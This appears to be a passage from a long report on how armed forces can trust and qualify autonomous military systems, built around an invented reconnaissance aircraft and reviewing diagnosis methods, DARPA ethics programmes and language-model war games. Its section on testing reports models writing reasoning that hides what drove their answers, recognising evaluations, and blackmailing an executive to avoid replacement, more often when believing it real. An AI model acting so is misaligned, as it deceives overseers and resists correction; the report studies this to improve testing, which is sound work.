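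The fifth step describes practice in 2018, which Roff and Danks thought armed forces could change through specialist handlers, joint training and a different way of developing weapons. The British training card connects their concerns with a November 2024 Ministry of Defence directive, which requires suitably qualified staff, designs that operators can understand, and assessment throughout a system's life. In principle, British users now have a better chance of learning why a system behaves as it does, though they still need to know what to look for.

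### A supply column and a bus

Suppose a headquarters tells the invented aircraft to follow a column of 12 military lorries until dark and report the column's position every five minutes. Artillery officers will use the reports to decide whether to fire. After two hours, people fleeing a nearby town reach the same road. Forty cars, some tractors and a bus push in among the lorries, and soon families are sitting on the lorries too.

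The aircraft keeps the column in view and continues to send accurate positions. Its testers had scored it on those two things in 299 trial missions, all on military ranges without civilians, so by their measures this is an excellent flight. A human pilot would almost certainly have reported the civilians within a minute or two without being ordered to.

### Values: what the aircraft gives up, and for what

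Instructors learn something about a pilot's values by watching what he or she gives up when two aims conflict, such as whether a student abandons a photograph to keep a safe distance from another aircraft. They presume the rest of the pilot's values, and nobody asks a reconnaissance pilot to prove that she would rather lose sight of a lorry than help to kill a busload of families.

Route-planning software also trades one aim against another, and its designers may write the exchange rates down as numbers. Suppose the planner gains one point for each minute it keeps the column in view and loses 500 if the enemy shoots the aircraft down. To see who has joined the road, the aircraft would have to descend for six minutes, lose sight of the column for that time and accept a 2 per cent risk of being shot down. The descent costs

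6 + 0.02 × 500 = 16 points.

The aircraft descends if its designers gave 20 points for identifying newcomers on the road, and stays high if they gave none. On a road with no newcomers, both versions fly the same route and get the same score, so testers could not tell from the 299 trial missions which version the Air Force had bought. If the software learned its trade-offs by trial and error, testers may have no such point values to read.

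Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, gives the example of a system that might find enemy vehicles and guide weapons into them capably and reliably without taking account of nearby civilians. Another system might strike less reliably because its designers had built in restraint, and it could be the more ethical of the two. Wood draws on research by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who studied how ordinary people use words connected with trust. They found four components: reliable, capable, sincere and ethical. The first two make up performance trust and the last two moral trust. People mostly apply performance trust to machines.

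So no single scale of trustworthiness can rank the two systems. Wood adds that which one is more trustworthy also depends on the user. Peacekeepers might distrust a highly lethal drone that a regular army fighting another army would trust completely. Wood includes Roff and Danks among writers who treat trust too simply. That seems harsh, because they had already divided trust into two kinds.

Trusting a machine takes more than understanding its values. An intelligence officer may understand an enemy commander's values well enough to predict his decisions without trusting him. The 2019 model of trust is based on shared values, and its examples are the Spartan king Leonidas trusting his soldiers and a client trusting an architect. An assessor has to learn what trade-offs the aircraft makes, and then decide whether the Air Force would accept them from a pilot.

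### Beliefs: what the aircraft takes the situation to be

An examiner can ask a pilot what they thought was happening. A debriefing sometimes reveals that a pilot did the right thing because of a mistake. For example, the pilot may have turned away from a radar that was not there and so avoided a real one. The examiner also assumes a great deal, including that a pilot who sees a crowd on a road recognises that these are people who can be hurt.

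The aircraft's software also estimates the situation, perhaps as a list of objects with a position, a type and a probability for each. Suppose its developers trained it mainly on military traffic. The bus is about as long as a lorry and moves at the same speed in the same line, so the software records it as a thirteenth lorry. The testers score the aircraft by comparing the reported centre of the column with the real one. A bus in the middle hardly moves the centre, so the mistake barely lowers the aircraft's score.

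The aircraft began by following a military column and is now watching refugees with some military lorries among them, a larger change that it has also failed to detect. Danks told Increment that researchers are very good at building systems that are reliable in particular contexts, but not necessarily at building ones that can identify their context or recognise that it has changed. A pilot who misidentified one vehicle could still notice that this had become a different kind of mission.

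If an enemy learned that the aircraft treated every vehicle in the line as a lorry, they could send the real lorries down side roads one at a time and leave the aircraft to follow farm traffic.

### Expectations: what the aircraft and its headquarters count on

People who work together rely on expectations that nobody has written down. When a pilot reports only a position, her headquarters assumes she has nothing unusual to report. She expects someone to look at her pictures before the guns fire, and she expects the officers to reconsider after a call about civilians. An assessor hears some of these expectations in the crew's briefings and radio calls. The assessor can probably assume that a pilot shares the rest if she has spent months in the same units as the people at the other end of the radio.

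The aircraft sends its position every five minutes, as ordered. Its designers assumed that analysts would check every picture for civilians. The analysts had always worked with human crews, so they assumed that the aircraft would report any civilians. Both assumptions are reasonable, but together they leave nobody looking for the bus. The testers score the messages the aircraft sends, but not what headquarters infers when the aircraft doesn't report something. People make this kind of mistake too, as American pilots and controllers did over Iraq in 1994, but they share enough habits to catch many of these mistakes.

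One remedy is to write the expectations down. *Meaningful human command* (2023) treats trust between people and military AI as an explicit contract, which limits the trust and places obligations on the developer as well as the system. For the supply column, the contract might require the aircraft to mark its report and send a picture whenever people come within 200 metres of a tracked vehicle. It might also forbid the artillery to fire until an analyst has looked at a recent picture. After an incident, investigators could check which obligations had not been met, and who had failed to meet them.

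This would close the gap between the designers and the analysts, provided the aircraft can recognise people and the contract's writers anticipated refugees. The chapter acknowledges that a contract may not explain everything a system does if some of its behaviour is emergent, meaning nobody designed it.

An assessor who saw only the aircraft's reports could not tell which of the following faults had caused them to omit any mention of civilians, and each fault needs a different repair.

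| What happened in the aircraft | What its owners should change | Where the fault would otherwise recur |
|---|---|---|
| The software recorded the bus as a lorry | The training pictures and the categories | On any road with civilian traffic, however many points the planner gives for protecting civilians |
| The software recognised the civilians, but the planner gave them no weight | The planner's trade-offs | On any mission where protecting people costs time or puts the aircraft at risk |
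| The software recognised and weighed the civilians but had no instruction to report them | The reporting rules and the headquarters' procedures | Whenever the headquarters expects to hear about something it hasn't asked for |

### Keeping the mission narrow

Thin trust might be enough if the Air Force used the aircraft only on missions where it behaves predictably, as a restricted licence is meant to ensure. It is enough for some missions. If the aircraft only photographs icebergs, for example, nobody needs to know how it would weigh harm to civilians. Roff and Danks could accept this without giving up any of their argument, which doesn't cover machines that stay predictable. But the more missions an air force can restrict in this way, the fewer machines their argument applies to.

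Narrowing stops working in the case of the supply column. The flight began within its licence, on a known road in daylight and light wind, and then other people changed the mission. As with jamming, planners could not have known this before takeoff, so the aircraft has to detect that it has left its licence, and Danks doubts that engineers are good at building systems that can do this. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute on autonomous wingmen calls the required quality "humility". Aviators should know which conditions strain an AI's decision-making and how it will respond to the uncertainty.

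With a narrow licence, an assessor can therefore ignore most of the aircraft's trade-offs, but still has to know what the aircraft uses to detect the limits of its licence and what it does when it reaches them.

Closer human control would also limit the need for trust. McFarland observes in *Reconciling Trust and Control* that developers usually talk about trust, which accepts some uncertainty about what an AI system will do, while lawyers usually ask whether responsible people can reliably guide it. A controller who watched the aircraft's video throughout the flight would probably notice the bus. The Air Force would then have little need to know how the aircraft weighs harm to civilians, but it would lose much of the benefit of an aircraft that works alone.

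### Trusting a stranger's wings

Soldiers often rely on people they have never met. A fighter pilot who refuels in flight knows that the tanker's crew are qualified but knows nothing about their values. The Naval Institute article describes a naval aviator's wings as a symbol of "institutional trust" because they certify that the person has met the standards of an established process. It adds that trust in an aircraft depends partly on trust in people, since an experienced plane captain signs off the checks before a flight. If qualification is enough for people to trust a stranger, it might also be enough for them to trust a machine.

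The instructors behind the stranger's badge, though, spent months with that person and knew what kind of student they had. The fighter pilot doesn't have thick trust in the tanker crew, but someone in the institution did, and the pilot relies on that person's judgement. An institution can award the same badge to a machine, but the badge justifies only as much trust as the knowledge behind it. If that knowledge is only a trial record, the badge supports only thin trust.

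The objection is still a reason to revise Roff and Danks's argument, which puts the burden of understanding the weapon on the soldiers who use it. Most of them could probably manage with thin trust in the machine and well-founded trust in an assessor who understands it. The Naval Institute article similarly proposes to certify each AI in a process that ties it closely to particular software, a particular aircraft and a particular mission, and to have specialists in each squadron who can interpret the machine for everyone else.

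### Simpson on robots among civilians

How the aircraft works also matters to the families on the road, and a badge awarded by a foreign air force is unlikely to reassure them. In "Robots, Trust and War" (2011), the philosopher Thomas Simpson considered people in their position during counter-insurgency, when fighters hide among the population and an army has to win the population's trust. He argued that an army made up mostly of robots would fail to win that trust, for two reasons.

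Simpson distinguished predicting what someone will do from expecting that person to take you into account. He argued that the second kind of trust most often depends on good character, meaning a stable sense of what matters and the competence to act sensibly on it. Robots instead follow rules, which produce perverse results in unforeseen cases. If engineers built robots with good motives, people would begin to care about them and hold them morally responsible. Sending them to war in place of soldiers would then only move the risk from soldiers to robots that people also cared about.

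Simpson's other reason was that civilians would doubt the commitment of a government that risked no soldiers, because it could leave whenever it liked. Robots appeal to the army because they remove that risk, but he thought this would also make them hard for the population to trust.

Carol Lord disputed both claims in a 2019 reply to Simpson. She argued that civilians seldom have evidence of a soldier's character. Soldiers act under orders, watched by officers and facing punishment for misconduct, so a villager can't tell whether a soldier behaves well out of decency or fear. She thought people more often trust someone in a role. She trusts her mechanic to repair her car because he is competent and has made a commitment to her as a tradesman, and she doesn't need to know whether he is a good man. Good character could even be a disadvantage, because a soldier who has it may refuse to do what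 the army or the villager wants.

Lord also thought that civilians could interpret the use of robots in the opposite way. Governments come under pressure to withdraw when their soldiers die, so an army that loses none might stay for decades. Neither philosopher had surveyed civilians, and this part of the dispute needs evidence about how populations react.

The example of the mechanic is a good answer to the claim that trust normally requires good character, but it applies less well to the families on the road. Unlike a mechanic's customers, the families don't know what the aircraft is supposed to do and have no one to complain to if it doesn't do it. They can judge only the armed force that sent it, largely by how that force has treated people like them before.

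Simpson and Müller (2016) later argued in *Just War and Robots' Killings* that killer robots can be morally permissible under just war theory, the traditional account of when and how a state may fight. This is compatible with Simpson's earlier position, because an army may be permitted to use a weapon that does nothing to win over the population.

### Values that nobody measures in people

Lord's point about discipline can also count against Roff and Danks. If rules and punishments explain most of a soldier's good conduct, his comrades may know less about his values than they think. Air Force examiners don't grade loyalty or temperament, and some people who have passed every evaluation later commit crimes in war. Asking for evidence of a machine's values may seem unfair when the evidence about people's values is so poor.

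Comrades have better evidence about a soldier than villagers do, because they live with him for months and see how he treats prisoners, recruits and stray dogs when no officer is present. Discipline also works through motives that an assessor understands, such as fear of prison and the wish for other people's respect. A court martial does not deter software, but designers can write prohibitions into it. These may be more dependable than a threat of punishment, but only when the software recognises that a prohibition applies.

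The objection is right that nobody should demand proof of good character from a machine, but an assessor does need to know how it settles the conflicts its missions are likely to produce. The British defence research institute RUSI takes a similar position. It holds that people can trust an AI system by having certain expectations of its behaviour, without attributing intentions or morality to it. But it considers performance and reliability insufficient by themselves, and wants armed forces to adapt their command structures, culture and leadership too.

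### The US regulator's advice against personifying AI

A more basic objection is that software has no values or beliefs, so assessors are wrong to look for them. The US civil aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), has published a *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* that advises developers to avoid personifying AI and to treat it "as an algorithm or computer, not as a human". According to the FAA, AI can perform the functions of an autopilot but can't be a copilot.

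The FAA gives two reasons. The first is that when automation takes over a task, responsibility moves from the operator to the designer, and talk of AI as a colleague suggests that the machine itself could be accountable. The second is that pilots have to understand how automation works and fails. If they think of it as a person, they will expect it to fail as a person does, and may believe they can reason or negotiate with it.

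The second reason is serious for anyone who wants thick trust in a machine. Suppose the Air Force corrects the planner, and officers begin to say that the aircraft cares about civilians. They would expect it to hold back near an ambulance, or near farmers working in a field at night. That inference would be sound for a pilot, whose concern for civilians covers all these cases. In the aircraft, however, the extra points apply only to objects that the software has placed in the right category, and it may have no category for the warm shapes of farmers on foot in the dark.

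Roff and Danks concede much of this in their slides, where they write that autonomous weapons do not have human beliefs, desires or reasons and are neither mere tools nor moral agents. An assessor can also ask their questions without those words: which aims the planner trades for others, what its estimate of the situation contains, and what it relies on other people and systems to do. The FAA comes close to asking the last question, since it wants designers to separate the responsibilities they assign to people from the requirements they assign to the system.

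People who know that a colleague is humane can form expectations about how she will act in thousands of situations, most of which nobody has discussed with her. An assessor who knows the trade-offs made by an aircraft's planning software can do this only where the software classifies the situation correctly and the same trade-offs apply. The assessor may therefore understand the aircraft very well and still have a narrower basis for trusting it than a squadron commander has for trusting an average pilot.

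The FAA's roadmap also addresses a simpler problem, the safety of civil flight, and leaves the ethical use of AI outside its scope. Civil regulators can usually agree on what a system should achieve and then check whether it does. A reconnaissance aircraft over a crowded road has to balance the mission against its own survival and other people's lives, and someone has to examine those trade-offs, whatever they are called.

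### Trust without grounds

People readily trust machines that haven't earned it. Lord mentions ELIZA, an early chatbot that did little more than rephrase what users typed. Its inventor found his secretary confiding in it. Owners of robot vacuum cleaners develop social feelings towards them. In experiments, people have been polite to computers even while denying that the machines have any human traits. Lord took this as evidence that civilians could come to trust military robots regardless of how the robots worked internally.

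The same findings are a warning to anyone who has to judge whether an aircraft is fit for a mission. After a few months, its squadron will probably have given it a nickname and will tell stories about the day it sensibly turned back from a storm. They will feel that they know it, and perhaps they do, but they might feel the same if it had turned back because of a faulty fuel sensor. Even an accurate understanding may not last, because a software update can change the planner's trade-offs between one flight and the next, while a colleague's character seldom changes that quickly.

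Roff and Danks asked for understanding, which is different from a squadron's affection for its aircraft. The long joint training they recommend is likely to produce both, and the squadron may not be able to tell them apart. The squadron's confidence is therefore weak evidence about the aircraft unless its members can also correctly predict what the aircraft would do in an unfamiliar situation.

Armed forces also have their own reasons to encourage trust. *Trusting technology to wage war* (2024), an analysis of British, American and Australian military documents, argues that the language of trust helps armed forces adopt these technologies and pushes aside the question of whom they will be used against and why. Suppose the 12 lorries are carrying food to a besieged town. An aircraft might recognise every civilian on the road, give their safety as much weight as a humane pilot would and report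 them at once. Its users would then be right to trust it, but the people who ordered it to follow the lorries would still have to justify the order.

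## Testing the reasons behind a machine's behaviour

After a bad flight, an examiner asks the pilot what happened. The answer usually shows whether the pilot misread the situation, misjudged what would follow, or understood both and still chose badly. An assessor needs the same information about a machine to predict what it will do in conditions the trials did not cover. Most of that information has to come from the records the machine makes as it works and from tests designed to reveal its priorities.

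Sparrow and colleagues call the first kind of work diagnosis. They divide a machine's decision into three steps. Perception turns sensor signals into objects and conditions, reasoning works out what these mean and what is likely to happen next, and selection picks a course of action. When a machine does something wrong, nobody can tell from the action alone which step failed, or whether the sensor was broken.

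### One route, three faults

Suppose the invented aircraft has to photograph a bridge. The direct route takes 10 minutes and passes an air-defence radar, with a 4 per cent chance that the enemy shoots the aircraft down. A detour behind a ridge takes 19 minutes and is safe. The planner gives each route one point per minute plus 500 times the chance of losing the aircraft, and chooses the route with the lower score. The direct route should score 10 + 0.04 × 500 = 30 points and the detour 19, so the aircraft should take the detour.

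The aircraft flies the direct route and returns with a good photograph, as it would 96 times in 100. The testers notice the error only because they know where the radar was. Any of the following faults could have caused the error.

| Fault | What the planner worked with | Cost of the direct route | Record that reveals the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | A radar 40 kilometres from its true position, so no risk | 10 | The sensor data, and each change they made to the aircraft's map |
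| Reasoning | The right position, but a prediction that the ridge would hide the aircraft, so a risk of 0.5 per cent | 12.5 | The routes considered, with the predicted time and risk of each |
| Selection | The right risk, but a charge of only 100 points for losing the aircraft | 14 | The points for each route, and the exchange rates in force |

All three costs are below 19, so all three faults produce the same flight. Each fault needs a different repair, as with the unreported civilians on the road.

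With the records in hand, testers can confirm the diagnosis in a simulator by correcting one step at a time. They first give the planner the radar's true position. If it now takes the detour, perception was at fault. If it doesn't, they also give it the true risk, and if it then takes the detour, reasoning was at fault. If the aircraft still flies direct, the fault is in selection. Testers must keep each correction in place while making the next, because a machine can have two faults at once. With a misplaced radar and a charge of 100 points, for example, correcting the map alone doesn't change the route, and a tester who stopped there would wrongly conclude that the map error was harmless.

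Real systems are harder to examine. A machine's internal picture of the world may look nothing like a person's, so someone has to translate it before comparing it with the facts. The picture can also be accurate but omit something the machine needs. Sparrow and colleagues give the example of a car that measures the grip of its wheels but not the temperature, and so brakes badly on ice. The remedy might be another sensor rather than better software. They also concede that some forms of AI do not cleanly separate the three steps. If a single neural network turns camera images directly into steering commands, there may be no list of routes to record. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) warn in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that nobody may be able to audit the basis of such a model's decisions with high confidence.

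### The Uber crash in Arizona

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Sparrow and colleagues, writing before the investigation had finished, used the crash to show that many explanations could fit the same event. The car might have misclassified her as something harmless, such as a plastic bag, or miscalculated her position relative to the road. Both would be failures of perception. It might have predicted that she would be out of the way in time, which would be a failure of reasoning. Or it might have identified the hazard correctly and left the response to the safety driver, because its designers wanted to avoid braking for false alarms.

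The US National Transportation Safety Board answered the question in 2019, largely from the car's data. The car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It kept changing its classification, from vehicle to unknown object to bicycle, and discarded the record of her earlier movement each time, so it could not predict her path. Its design did not account for people crossing the road outside a pedestrian crossing. When the software did recognise an imminent collision, it held off braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because of false alarms.

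The car failed at every step, so a better classifier would have removed only part of the danger. Without the recorded classifications and predictions, the investigators would have known little except that the car had not stopped.

### Holding a machine to its stated principles

Diagnosis usually starts after something has gone wrong, but *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lyons, Clark and colleagues, 2017) proposes looking for revealing cases earlier. The designers first state the machine's purpose and priorities in broad terms, such as whether it accepts delay to reduce risk. Testers then put it through scenarios that make those priorities hard to keep, with conflicting goals, contradictory reports and failed radio links. Some scenarios are also morally contentious. The exercises become harder as trainees learn how the machine reacts. After each one, trainees may have to explain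 why the machine's behaviour differed from its stated intention, and they can question the machine about its reasons.

The invented aircraft's stated principle might be that it avoids towns when its engine is failing, even if that means losing photographs. Testers could overheat the engine in a simulator and put a town on the direct route home. In successive runs, avoiding the town means losing one photograph, then two, then five. If the aircraft goes round the town when it would lose two photographs but flies over it when it would lose five, the stated principle is false, and the testers have learned roughly what the real one is. They can do this without access to the planner's code, so the method is useful for software that learned its trade-offs by trial and error.

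Lyons and colleagues reported no trial of their proposal. It requires designers who can state the machine's principles, and it cannot show that those principles are good. For example, an aircraft that consistently prioritised photographs over the safety of towns would pass if its designers had stated that priority.

### In the Moment: whose values does the machine share?

Sometimes nobody can state the right principle. DARPA's In the Moment programme deals with decisions on which experts disagree, and its main example is triage, in which a medic decides whom to treat first. When it announced the programme, DARPA explained that the usual methods of evaluating AI require people to agree on the right outcome.

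The programme's researchers therefore measure a decision-maker's position on a scale instead of marking answers right or wrong. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) describes an early set of scenarios, each written to test one attribute, such as risk aversion. The answers are labelled high or low in that attribute. People and software can answer the same questions, and engineers can then set the software to decide as a particular medic would.

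The fullest recent results are in slides by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*. They analysed 64 American military medical staff, most of them combat medics, and measured four attributes:

- how far a medic gives priority to patients who were not to blame for the incident
- how far a medic favours patients from his or her own unit
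- how much weight a medic gives to personal safety
- whether a medic searches for more casualties or stays with the present ones.

On all four, the adjusted software matched its human target better than the unadjusted software did. Participants rated a decision-maker as more trustworthy the more its choices resembled their own, but the correlation was only .22 for single attributes and .23 for combinations. Similarity therefore accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in trust. When participants had to choose between the two versions of the software, they chose the adjusted one 85 per cent of the time.

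*Building AI That Humans Can Trust*, a page by Kitware, one of the programme's contractors, also gives a figure of 85 per cent, but as DARPA's target for the share of decisions that people delegate to AI. The two numbers measure different things, since someone who has to choose between two programs may want neither.

The most useful result for an assessor may be that the medics' answers predicted how they behaved in a freer virtual-reality exercise, including the order in which they treated patients. A short set of dilemmas can apparently measure something that carries over to action, at least in humans. British researchers ran a related trial in October 2025, described in *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* by Dstl, the UK defence ministry's research laboratory. Participants first answered dilemmas at a desk and in virtual reality, then decided whether to delegate to another "medic".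 They learned only afterwards that the medic was an AI. Dstl announced the trial in March 2026 without giving findings.

The first reason for caution in using this method for qualification is that matching a person is good only if the person is right. The Geneva Conventions allow only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment. When injuries are equally severe, there may be no such reason, and a medic's preference for their own unit could break the tie. Software that weights this preference heavily might also favour that unit when the injuries differ, and it would still match the medic it copied.

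A machine can reach the same decision as a person for different reasons. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), an online study of everyday dilemmas, separates decisions from reasons by giving each participant three AI advisers. One matches both the decision that the participant's values favour and the reasons for it, one matches only the decision, and one matches only the reasons. An assessor could build military scenarios in the same way, so that a machine with the wrong priorities would eventually give a different answer from one with the right priorities.

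Values set by an instruction are also easy to change. In a triage case in *ALIGN* (2025), a language model has to choose which of two injured people to treat first, a thief or a person who tried to stop him. An instruction to give high weight to moral desert led the model to choose the second person, on the grounds that he or she had more "moral merit". A qualification for such a system would have to cover the instruction as well as the model.

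### ASIMOV: a number for ethical readiness

DARPA's other programme, Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV), concerns weapons and other military systems. It aims to measure how ethically difficult a scenario is and how ready a machine is to perform in it. DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts, each for a different approach. Keller reports in *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* that the programme's two phases last 24 months in total.

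*Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a DARPA-funded paper by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, proposes a score made of a number and an optional letter. A 0 means the proposed use is illegal, a 1 means it meets the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it, and higher numbers mean it does better. Letters record abilities that the law doesn't require. An A means the machine deliberately tries to reduce harm to civilians, even at some sacrifice. In the test case, an armed drone finds an enemy convoy inside a zone where it may attack, with a hospital to the west, a block of flats to the north and a lone taxi to the south. A simulator then produces many variants of this scenario. The paper describes the method but gives no test results.

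*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) presents results from a similar scheme, which tests a small drone that searches for targets such as mobile radars and reports them. The scheme breaks five broad principles, such as reliability and traceability, into 135 things that a simulator can measure. Each has a difficulty from 0 to 100 that depends on conditions such as fog and altitude. A success earns credit only for the easiest of those conditions, so a drone gets little credit for spotting a vehicle through thick fog from just above it. The simulator can also replace the drone's detections with the true positions, which helps testers separate faulty perception from faulty reasoning.

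The scheme gives two numbers, a score for difficulty and a "confidence", which is the share of requirements the drone met. In one example, a drone meets requirements of difficulty 30, 50 and 80, so it scores 30, the lowest of the three, with 100 per cent confidence. On the next run it fails only the easiest requirement. Because the scheme drops failed requirements before taking the lowest, the score rises to 50, while confidence falls to two-thirds. Anyone who read only the score would think the drone had improved.

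Across 215 simulated set-ups at 12 levels of difficulty, the drone received a low confidence score on a crucial requirement, refraining from marking targets near bystanders. An overall score could easily hide this, because if 100 requirements count equally, complete failure on that one lowers the total by only one point. A readiness score would need critical areas like those of a check ride, where failing one means failing the whole test.

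*Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) makes a related proposal to run a digital copy of an autonomous weapon through generated scenarios in which protecting its own side conflicts with limiting harm to others. This would show how the weapon trades one against the other.

### Debriefing in pilots' language

Air Force pilots learn a great deal from debriefings, and officers want to be able to debrief their uncrewed wingmen too. Lieutenant Colonel Jensen of the Experimental Operations Unit said that the current post-flight analysis, done by engineers, would not suit an operational squadron. Cantwell reported that Jensen wants software that can explain in "pilot language" what it did and why. The Air Force and outside partners were still building these tools in early 2026.

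Such a tool would turn the records needed for diagnosis into an explanation such as "went north because the southern route passed within range of the radar", which a squadron could use the same evening. But a log of every reading, option and score is hard to summarise correctly. *Atlas* (2026) examined how researchers keep track of AI agents' work on long research tasks, and all 12 participants had difficulty reconstructing what the agent had decided and why. One discovered only by accident that an agent had used 20 samples in an experiment instead of 2,000. Another said that when the agent gave reasons for its options, they followed its top recommendation 80 per cent of the time.

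Clear explanations make people more willing to go along with a machine, whether or not they should. Lyons and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot made mistakes while guiding volunteers through a virtual building, then offered to lead them out in an emergency. An explanation or apology straight after a mistake had no effect on their trust, but the same words restored it completely when given just before they chose whether to follow the robot. Listeners' confidence is therefore poor evidence that an explanation is true.

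A better check is to treat the explanation as a prediction. If the aircraft went north because of the radar, it should go south once testers remove the radar in a simulator. If it still goes north, the explanation is wrong or leaves something out. An assessor could take 20 explanations from ordinary flights, change the circumstance each one cites and count how often the decision changes as it should. The assessor could also change details that the explanation didn't mention, which should make no difference.

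### Language models in simulated crises

The invented aircraft's planner need not be a language model, but some military systems are. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list Defense Llama, an American system for command and targeting, and China's ChatBIT among those already demonstrated. Assessors can question such models in plain English, so measuring their preferences takes fairly little effort.

The political scientist Benjamin Jensen and colleagues did this on a large scale in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025). They gave seven models 400 expert-written scenarios on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Qwen2 72B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models also often recommended less forceful action for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. Developers have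 since replaced all these models, so the rankings are mainly of historical interest. The differences between models matter more because a military that changes supplier could also change how readily its advisory software recommends force.

*AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, reports longer simulations in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 per cent of the 21 games, and no model ever chose to give in. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline. The sample is small and every game began in a crisis, so the 95 per cent figure doesn't apply to diplomacy in general. The effect of the deadline is probably more useful to an assessor, because a test without one would have given a misleading picture of how GPT-5.2 behaves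 under pressure.

A model may escalate often because it overestimates the danger it faces, or because it estimates the danger correctly and prefers to strike. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) uses a design that could separate these causes. The version given to people includes a drone-navigation task and a medical task. In the medical task, participants watch a simulated patient's condition develop, report how dangerous it seems and then set the urgency of treatment. Because the estimate and the decision are recorded separately, a researcher can distinguish a decision-maker who sees little risk from one who sees the risk and accepts it. The main result is that some models have consistent attitudes to risk, but a licensing authority cannot assume that all do. If a model's attitude is inconsistent, measuring it in one setting is of little use in predicting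 it in another.

### When the stated reason isn't the real one

All these methods treat a machine's answers or choices as signs of something more lasting. Stated reasons are the least reliable sign. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined cases where a hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent. In the rest, the reasoning gave a different route to the answer. A debriefing based on such reasoning would seem complete but omit what caused the machine's answer.

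Answers also vary with wording. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) asked five language models for free-form advice in a simulated military crisis, and all five gave inconsistent advice. For most of the models, rewording the question without changing its meaning could alter the advice more than their built-in randomness did. An assessor should therefore ask each question in many forms and report the spread of answers. If a model recommends a strike in 10 per cent of wordings and restraint in the rest, "restrained" is a poor description of it, because the enemy or a tired staff officer may use one of the wordings that leads it to recommend a strike.

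The most awkward problem is that a machine may behave differently when it is being tested, and it doesn't need advanced AI to do so. In 2015 American regulators found that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The cars ran cleanly during the test but emitted on the road up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides.

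Language models can pick up signs that they are being tested without anyone programming them to. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one item from a test and one from real use, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test item as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and the human comparison group reached 92.

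A model's recognition that it is being tested matters only if it changes the model's behaviour, and sometimes it seems to. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* experiments (2025), Claude Opus 4 worked as an email assistant at a fictional company and could avoid being replaced by blackmailing an executive. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was in a test. These figures don't prove that the belief caused the difference, since the model's written remarks may be as unreliable as its other stated reasons. But a tester who saw mostly runs of the second kind would have badly underestimated the risk of blackmail.

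The risk that the invented aircraft's software will recognise a test depends on what data it receives. A planner that receives only wind, fuel and radar positions has little information to distinguish a test from a real mission, although unnaturally steady wind in a simulator might be enough. Testers can reduce the risk by replaying recordings from real missions with one detail changed. They can also compare the machine's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in service. A large difference should count against the machine even if the service flights went well.

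### Candidates who perform for the examiner

Human candidates do all of this too. Pilots fly more carefully with an examiner on board, which is one reason the Air Force holds some check rides without notice. People also give false reasons for their actions, often sincerely. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the right. When asked why, they cited its quality, and none mentioned its position.

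The examiner can still correct for much of this, because everyone has long experience of how people bluff, and a pilot who can keep up a performance for an hour can hardly do so for months in a squadron. An assessor has no comparable experience of machines, and errors in a machine's account of itself may not follow a familiar pattern.

In other respects a machine is easier to test than a pilot. If the aircraft keeps good records, testers can look up the radar position it was using when it made a decision, which an examiner can't do with a pilot's memory. They can also rerun its decisions in a simulator. They can therefore rely less on what it reports about itself.

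### Recovering values, beliefs and expectations

The methods recover different parts of what an examiner would know about a pilot.

| Method | Values | Beliefs | Expectations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis from records | The exchange rates behind past choices, if the planner stores them | Most of them, where someone can translate the machine's picture of the world | Few |
| Scenarios against stated principles | Where the machine abandons a principle, and at what price | How it handles missing or contradictory reports | Some, if people take part |
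| Dilemmas with no agreed answer | Its position on the attributes tested | Few, unless it reports its estimate separately | Few |
| Debriefs | Those it states, once tests have confirmed them | What it took the situation to be | Some, if someone asks what it relied on others to do |
| Language-model surveys and war games | Average tendencies, for one model and a range of wordings | Those it writes down, with doubts about their accuracy | How it expects an opponent to respond |

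A machine's beliefs are the easiest to recover, provided engineers design the system from the start to record them. Its values take more work to identify because testers have to devise situations in which those values conflict, and a new software version or instruction can change the result.

Assessors still mostly cannot examine expectations. In the supply column case, half of the misunderstanding was in the headquarters, so an assessor could read every record on board and run every dilemma in a simulator without finding out that nobody was looking for civilians. To discover this, testers would have to put real analysts at the other end of the link, send a bus onto the road and see whether anyone called off the guns.

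## Preparing and qualifying the people who work with the machine

A machine that passes every trial can still be unfit for a mission because the people who work with it misunderstand it, as the headquarters did in the supply column case.

People have calibrated trust in a machine when they rely on it as much as its performance in the current situation justifies. They over-rely when they accept its work when they should have checked or replaced it, and under-rely when they reject work better than their own.

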